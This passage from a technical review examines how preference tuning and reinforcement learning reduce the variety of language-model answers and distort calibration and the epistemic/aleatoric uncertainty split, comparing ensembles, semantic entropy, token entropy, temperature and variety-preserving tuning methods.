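The Instruct version started from the Think model after SFT, so training on broader data restored some of the lost variety, which suggests that narrow training data caused much of the loss. Reinforcement learning alone had little effect on average but a large effect on particular tasks. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, that stage alone reduced the Instruct version's variety by 37% of the base model's level. Stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning did not restore the variety.

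Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the lost variety is in meaning, not wording. In creative writing, for example, Think used more varied phrases than the base model, but the encoder rated its stories as much more similar to one another. However, Hoche and colleagues found that sentence encoders can rate contradictory answers as very similar. On questions about contested values, Think's answers still tended to contradict one another according to an entailment model, even though their measured variety had fallen by 78%. Part of the loss may therefore be in style or topic.

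Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. On GSM8K, the base model was right 56% of the time and Think 93%, so Think's answers had to become more alike. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 83% of the drop in variety remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a programming test. Removing errors reduces epistemic uncertainty, so a lower spread is appropriate when it comes from fewer errors.

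Other results on reinforcement learning are less favorable. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures variety by how improbable each new response is under a model given the earlier ones. On two sets of prompts, variety fell at every stage, from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct answers, and that variety was lowest on questions the model had not solved. On those questions, the model is repeating its errors more consistently, since the narrowing can't come from replacing wrong answers with right ones.

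### When confidence exceeds accuracy

To test whether confidence matches accuracy, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned before answering. The failure with reasoning fits their theory, since a model that still has to work out an answer can't easily predict it in advance. Instruct models were not reliably calibrated in any format.

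Rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident. On the earlier questions, for which A is right 60% of the time, suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A model that always answers A earns 0.60 on average, while one that answers A 60% of the time earns 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. The reward therefore favors complete confidence in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. A KL penalty reduces this effect but does not remove it. At β = 0.1, a model that starts with the calibrated 60% reaches 92% at the optimum. The reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's Think and Instruct versions had no KL penalty.

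Tuning may also make a model's answers depend more on how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The base model was already well calibrated on individual paraphrases, whereas differences between paraphrases accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers. A chat model can therefore answer consistently under one wording and still change its answer under another.

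### Tuning methods that keep more variety

Slocum and colleagues propose a change to the objective, called Soft Preference Learning. The KL penalty is the cross-entropy of p and p_ref minus the entropy of p, so β controls two things at once: how closely the model follows p_ref and how much it spreads its answers. They give each its own weight and maximize

Σ p(y) r(y) + α H(p) − β [−Σ p(y) ln p_ref(y)].

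The probability of an answer at the optimum is then proportional to

p_ref(y)^(β/α) × s^(1/α).

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary preference tuning. A higher α lowers the power to which training raises the raters' shares. With an 80% to 20% preference for A and equal starting probabilities, A's probability falls from 99.9999% at α = 0.1 to 99.9% at 0.2, 94% at 0.5 and 80% at 1. Raising α acts like raising the temperature, but on whole answers instead of single tokens, so it keeps the answers in the same order of probability, whereas a high token temperature soon produces garbled text.

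Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1, because quality declined at higher values. They also report better calibration on multiple-choice tests. But even at α = 1, the method is designed to reproduce how many raters prefer each answer, not how often each answer is right, so the model will still favor a misconception that most raters share.

Diverse Preference Optimization (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO objective but changes the pairs of answers used for training. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one. This method samples a pool of answers and uses the rarest good one as the preferred answer and the most common bad one as the rejected answer. For example, if a model asked to name one part of the fire triangle usually says fuel, the preferred answer might be oxygen.

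When asked to invent a person with a name, a birthplace and a job, Llama 3.1 8B chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. The new method produced up to 45.6% more variety in these details than DPO, without lowering quality. Any properly formatted answer was acceptable in that test, but on factual questions the reward has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, or the method could encourage rare errors.

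*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) targets calibration directly. Its method samples several answers to a question and, in addition to the usual reward for correctness, rewards right answers that agree with the other samples and wrong answers that disagree with them. This is meant to make the model repeat itself when it is right and vary its answers when it is wrong, as semantic entropy requires. That goal suits questions with one right answer better than the fire triangle question, where even a well-informed model should vary its answers.

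## Do the two parts keep their meaning after preference tuning?

When tuning concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, both the epistemic and aleatoric terms can change even if the model has learned nothing. As a simplified example, suppose tuning raises each answer's probability to the fourth power and rescales the results to sum to one. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 then become 0.84 and 0.16. This is the same as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.25, and it keeps the answers in the same order.

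Raising the probabilities to the fourth power sharpens them much less than the optimum of the usual tuning objective would. If raters preferred answers in proportion to the probabilities the model already gave them, the optimum would raise those probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β. This exponent is 4 when β is 1/3 and 11 when β is 0.1, the highest value in common use.

### Sharpening the members of an ensemble

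The table shows the effect of the fourth power on three ensembles invented for illustration, each answering a question with two possible answers, A and B. Each cell gives the value in bits before and after sharpening.

| Members and their probabilities of A | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.35 |
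| Two models, 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.93 → 0.47 | 0.93 → 0.43 | 0.01 → 0.04 |
| Two clarifications, 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.72 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.96 |

In the first row, the models lean slightly in opposite directions. Their average is 50% both before and after, so total uncertainty stays at 1 bit. But the share that counts as epistemic rises from 3% to 35%, although neither model has gained or lost information. With the tenth power, that share would be 88%.

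The new label can be better or worse, depending on the question. If A and B are two guesses at Kalai's birthday, the uncertainty was already epistemic. The split had put nearly all of it in the average-entropy term because the two models spread their guesses similarly, and sharpening correctly moves some of it to the disagreement term. But if A is the president of the United States and B the president of France, the uncertainty comes from the question, which doesn't name a country. Sharpening then makes some of the uncertainty look epistemic, even though neither model lacks information. The same happens if A and B are both right, like "heat" and "fuel".

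In the second row, both models lean towards A. Total uncertainty halves and disagreement remains small. The models have merely become more confident, but someone who saw only the sharpened models would think that the question was fairly clear and the models were fairly well informed.

The third row shows input clarification, where the two terms have the opposite roles. Before sharpening, the model is 80% sure of its answer to each version of the question, and the method counts 0.72 bits as missing knowledge. After sharpening, it counts only 0.04 bits as missing knowledge and 0.96 bits as ambiguity. The higher ambiguity score may well be right, since A could be the correct answer under one reading and B under the other. But if the original 80% was well calibrated, the epistemic score is now too low, because the model still gets about a fifth of such clarified questions wrong.

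The same problem occurs with clear questions. The birthday question has only one version, so all its entropy counts as epistemic. If the model gives three dates probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, sharpening changes them to 0.89, 0.06 and 0.06. The epistemic score falls from 1.5 to 0.61 bits, even though sharpening adds no information about the date.

The average-entropy term therefore loses its meaning in both schemes. It depends on how much probability each member gives its top answer, which sharpening changes. If sharpening is strong enough, every member gives its top answer almost every time (unless two answers tie exactly), and the average entropy is close to zero. Total uncertainty and disagreement are then nearly equal, and both are close to the entropy of the members' top answers. For three models, this entropy can take only three values: zero if they all agree, 0.92 bits if one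 differs from the other two, and 1.58 bits if all three differ. It can still be informative, but only if the members, or the clarified versions, lead to different top answers.

### When tuning moves every model the same way

In the simple model, each member becomes more confident in the answer it already preferred. But preference tuning also moves models towards the answers raters like, which may be the same for every model. Suppose tuning multiplies the odds of A by ten for both models in the first row. At β = 0.1, tuning to the optimum has this effect if about 56% of raters prefer A. The probabilities of A become 0.94 and 0.87. Total uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.46 bits, and disagreement falls from 0.03 to 0.01 instead of rising to 0.35.

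If answer A is correct, both models have learned something from tuning, and the lower uncertainty is appropriate. But if A is a misconception that most raters share, the lower uncertainty is misleading because the models now agree on a wrong answer.

A shared shift is closer to the tuning objective than the fourth power is. If all the members have the same reward for each answer and the same β, the optimum multiplies all their odds by the same factor, so the ratio between two members' odds stays at 2.25 in this example. The fourth power would raise it to about 26. Models from different developers probably fall between these two cases, because they are tuned on different preference data.

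Ensemble disagreement also depends on whether the members diverge before or after preference tuning. Models pretrained and tuned by different developers can each concentrate probability on a different answer. Adapters trained on one instruct model all start from the same sharpened distribution, so they are likely to concentrate probability on the same answer.

Sampling settings can sharpen answers without any tuning. Hou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities of one-token answers before rescaling them. For the models in the first row, this alone would raise disagreement from 0.03 to 0.11 bits. Two studies of the same models can therefore divide the uncertainty differently just because they used different temperatures.

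### Base and instruct models compared

These calculations suggest that a model's own entropy should predict error less well after tuning, while disagreement between separately developed models should lose less of its predictive value. Tomov and colleagues' results on TriviaQA mostly fit this prediction. The table compares base and instruct versions of the same three models. Each score is the chance that a measure ranks two questions in the same order as the model's true divergence from the right answer.

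| Measure (base → instruct) | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.91 → 0.76 | 0.87 → 0.73 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.90 → 0.74 | 0.86 → 0.69 |
| Small neural network reading the activations | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.79 | 0.69 → 0.80 |
| Disagreement between the three models | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.87 |

For the base versions of Gemma and Qwen, semantic entropy did better than disagreement. For the instruct versions, disagreement did better in all three cases, mainly because semantic entropy had become less useful for Gemma and Qwen, though it improved slightly for Llama. Tomov and colleagues explain that the entropy of instruct models drops to zero on most questions, even on many that have several right answers. When a model gives the same answer in all 30 samples, there is no variation by which to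 rank its answers.

The networks that take the models' activations as input also improved for all three models. This suggests that an instruct model's internal state can still contain information about its errors when its sampled answers do not. However, these networks had the advantage of training on the divergence itself.

The comparison does not isolate preference tuning, because instruct models have also had supervised fine-tuning and sometimes other training. To match realistic use, Tomov and colleagues also sampled from each model with its own default settings for temperature and for excluding unlikely tokens, and these defaults can differ between base and instruct versions. The prompts differed too. The base models saw four worked examples, such as a question asking for a planet with rings and the answer "Saturn", while the instruct models were only told to reply with one word or phrase.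 Any of these differences could have made the instruct models' answers more uniform.

Liu's comparison of training stages comes closer to showing cause and effect. The Zephyr models share the same base weights, and Liu sampled from all of them at the same temperature, so it is reasonable to attribute the loss of variety between the last two stages to DPO with that recipe. But Liu counted groups of answers and did not test whether entropy became worse at finding errors. Liu's study shows that preference tuning can narrow a model's answers, and the other study shows that entropy ranks errors less well for two of three instruct models, but neither tests whether the narrowing causes the worse ranking.

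The TriviaQA results also do not show that tuning moves uncertainty from one term to the other, because Tomov and colleagues report how well disagreement ranks questions, not how large each term is before and after tuning. They set aleatoric uncertainty to zero for every TriviaQA question, so a high score shows only that disagreement predicts errors, not that it separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

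### Disagreement about confidently wrong answers

To test whether disagreement reveals confident errors, Hamidieh and colleagues pooled answers from all their tasks and divided them into thirds by aleatoric score. In the lowest third, where the models were most consistent, wrong answers had higher epistemic scores than right ones. This was also true of the most consistent 5% of answers. The difference shrank as the aleatoric score rose.

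Their scores behave much like the terms of a sharpened ensemble in this situation. When a model's answers all match, the aleatoric score is zero and the epistemic score equals the total.

The epistemic score clearly helps for some models and datasets. On HotpotQA and NQ-open, Qwen2.5's own consistency detected its errors slightly worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.46, while the epistemic score reached 0.68 and 0.70 on the same answers. But for Llama 3.1 on TruthfulQA, both scores were below 0.5 (0.47 and 0.42). Models that share one of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA will agree on it, so disagreement between them won't reveal the error.

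Confident errors also matter for deciding when to consult a second model. Hamidieh and colleagues object to methods that treat consistent answers as reliable and compare models only when the first one seems unsure. These methods save computation, but they skip the answers for which disagreement between models is most informative. Sharpening makes this worse because more of a model's errors then look confident.

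The extra information helped when models could withhold answers. On HotpotQA, the five models answered about 63% of questions correctly on average. When they withheld the 20% of answers with the highest aleatoric scores, accuracy on the rest was 66.2%. Withholding the 20% with the highest total scores instead raised it to 69.2%.

The mix of tasks could explain some of the difference in the pooled comparison. In translation, for instance, the models were nearly always right and tended to produce similar sentences, while in summarization they were usually wrong and could choose different facts. Pooling these tasks would make the models appear to disagree more on wrong answers, even if disagreement was unrelated to correctness within each task. The most consistent 5% is also only a few hundred answers, since there were 100 prompts per task.

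All five models were instruct models, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning caused their confident errors. Hamidieh and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, both of which make answers more uniform. Some of the repeated answers might have varied at a temperature of 1.

### Token entropy when all the samples agree

Even when a model's sampled answers all agree, the probabilities of its individual tokens may show some uncertainty. Suppose a model begins its answer with "3" 90% of the time and "15" the other 10%. Ten samples have a 35% chance of all beginning with "3", and the entropy estimated from them is then zero. The entropy calculated from the token probabilities is always 0.47 bits, because it includes "15" even when no sample begins with it.

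Liu compared token entropy with semantic entropy on TruthfulQA. To compute token entropy, Liu generated a single answer, always taking the most likely token, and averaged the entropy across tokens. On 40% of the questions (about 316), all ten of Qwen3-14B's sampled answers fell into a single group, so semantic entropy was always zero and its AUROC was 0.500 by definition. Token entropy scored 0.603 on these questions. On the remaining questions, token entropy scored 0.587 and semantic entropy 0.572, so the advantage comes mostly from the questions on which all samples agreed.

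An AUROC of 0.603 is still weak, and with about 316 questions the margin of error is around ±0.06. The answers were graded by a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, whose judgments matched TruthfulQA's reference answers only 77% of the time. In another experiment in the same paper, token entropy had an AUROC of just 0.52 over all 790 questions. Entropy worked in half of the topic categories and pointed in the wrong direction in the other half.

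Model size may matter too. Testing three instruct models on TruthfulQA, Liu found that token entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.54 for Qwen3-4B and 0.49 for Qwen3-14B. Three models from two families can't establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect a stronger signal from larger models. Token entropy did better on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, at 0.724, but answer length alone reached 0.849, probably because harder problems need longer solutions.

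Hamidieh and colleagues compared token entropy with cross-model disagreement on the same answers, using Mistral 7B as the reference model. Averaged over eight tasks, the AUROC was 0.57 for mean token entropy, 0.62 for the spread among the model's own answers, and 0.72 for the total score, which compares its answers with those of other models. Token entropy is therefore a poor substitute for a second model, and is useful mainly because it needs only one answer from one model.

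Token entropy doesn't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. It rises whether a model splits probability between two dates because it hasn't learned which is right, between "heat" and "fuel" because both are right, or between "It" and "The" because both are good ways to start a sentence.

### If the clarifying model is sharpened too

Input clarification depends on a model that writes the different readings of a question. If tuning has narrowed that model's output so much that it finds only one reading of the president question, the method leaves the question unchanged. With only one version, disagreement between versions is zero whatever the answering model does, and the method counts any remaining entropy as missing knowledge. If tuning has also sharpened the answering model so that it always names the president of the United States, that entropy is close to zero too, and an ambiguous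 question looks clear and easy. Sampling more answers wouldn't help, because disagreement between versions requires a second reading.

It isn't obvious how often this happens. Sharpening reduces the variety between separate replies, but a clarifying model can list several readings within one reply, so it could write the same list of five countries every time and still work. Liu cites Verbalized Sampling, a method by Zhang and others that recovered about two-thirds of a base model's variety through prompting alone.

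Tuned clarifying models also do not usually seem to fail by producing only one reading. In Walha and colleagues' test, GPT-4o wrote almost six versions per question, although annotators considered many of the questions clear. Yet Hou and colleagues attributed their weaker results on AmbigQA to readings that the clarifying model had missed. Tuning may have made the model favor one reading, or the model may never have known of the others. Comparing the base and instruct versions of one clarifying model would help to distinguish these explanations.

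### Base models as members

One possible remedy is to build the ensemble from base models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were reliably calibrated when they gave short answers, so the members' average entropy should have a clearer meaning than it would with tuned models.

The results of Tomov and colleagues are a partial test of this remedy. Disagreement among base models did slightly worse on TriviaQA than disagreement among instruct models, and both were close to guessing on MAQA*, whose questions have several right answers. Base members didn't improve the disagreement term, but they might still improve the average-entropy term. The researchers did not report whether that term matched the aleatoric uncertainty of their questions, though their datasets would allow this test because they include an estimate of the true answer frequencies.

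Base models can also spread their answers so widely that entropy barely distinguishes one question from another. In Liu's experiment, the base version of Qwen3-14B had an average entropy of 2.16 nats over groups of answers, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten samples, so nearly every answer fell in its own group. The base models in the TriviaQA test did not have this problem, probably because the worked examples led them to give short answers.

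Another difficulty is that people use the instruct model, not the base model. The base model may lack facts that the instruct model learned later, or contain facts that the instruct model no longer states. Developers could generate answers with the instruct model and use base models only to estimate the uncertainty, but the estimate would then describe a different model from the one that answered. Outsiders can't do this when a developer keeps the base model private.

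### Signals from inside the model

Token probabilities and activations are a natural choice when sampled answers agree, because they don't require varied samples. There is better evidence that they can find errors than that they can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In tests by Tomov and colleagues, networks reading the activations of instruct models scored 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA, which has no aleatoric uncertainty, but only 0.56 to 0.60 on MAQA*, which does. The networks could detect ignorance when it was the only kind of uncertainty present, but this doesn't show that they could tell the two kinds apart.

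Some token-level methods split the uncertainty about each token into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Liu describes one, TokUR by Zhang and others, which does this by making small changes to a model's weights. Its reported AUROC on a set of mathematics problems is 0.80 to 0.83. As with Grünefeld and colleagues' method, predicting errors doesn't show that each part measures what its name suggests. The ensemble members in such a method are slightly altered copies of one tuned model, so they could also share its bias toward certain answers.

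### Higher temperature

Raising the temperature is easier, and in the simple model it can undo sharpening exactly. If answers are one token long and tuning has raised their probabilities to the fourth power, sampling at a temperature of 4 turns 0.84 and 0.16 back into 0.6 and 0.4. Choosing that temperature requires knowing the power, which is unknown in real tuning and probably varies from question to question.

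Longer answers are a bigger obstacle because a high temperature garbles them. Slocum and colleagues give an example in which a two-sentence story about a doctor, sampled at a temperature of only 1.4, breaks down into invented words and fragments of code.

Correcting the frequencies after sampling isn't practical either. In the third row of the earlier table, sharpening reduces the probability of the less likely answer to each version from 20% to 0.4%. Ten samples would include that answer only about 4% of the time, and reweighting can't recover an answer that was never sampled.

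A higher temperature also can't reverse a shared shift towards preferred answers. In the example where tuning multiplied the odds of A by ten, the two models assigned probabilities of 0.94 and 0.87 to A. At a temperature of 4, these become 0.66 and 0.62. Both models still give A a higher probability than B, although one gave B the higher probability before tuning.

Liu measured how temperature affects the variety of one model's answers, but not how it affects the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. With five samples for each of 50 questions, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. Liu also tried three other sampling settings and concluded that none of them can undo the narrowing. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because all three settings restricted the model's choices more than the baseline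 did.

Temperature by itself also changes the split. Raising it brings each member's probabilities closer to equal, which increases the average entropy and usually reduces disagreement. The choice of temperature therefore partly determines how much uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

### Tuning that preserves variety

Changing the tuning itself avoids the damage that high token temperatures do to text. With the Soft Preference Learning method of Slocum and colleagues, the optimal probability of an answer is proportional to

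p_DPO(y)^(β/α),

where p_DPO is the optimum of ordinary preference tuning. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on whole answers. If ordinary tuning had raised a model's probabilities to the fourth power, setting α to 4β would restore them. But a shared shift would again remain, since the answers keep their order.

Slocum and colleagues evaluated the variety, quality, problem-solving and calibration of single models, not how an ensemble's uncertainty divides into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Their calibration results are the most relevant, because the average-entropy term can only measure aleatoric uncertainty if the members' probabilities are realistic. Liu proposes checking whether tuning methods designed to preserve variety, such as Diverse Preference Optimization, reduce the share of questions for which all answers fall into a single group. This would test whether the methods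 restore the variation that semantic entropy depends on, but a model's answers could become more varied without its probabilities becoming more accurate. Testing the split would require tuning several models with and without such a method and comparing both terms with known answer frequencies.
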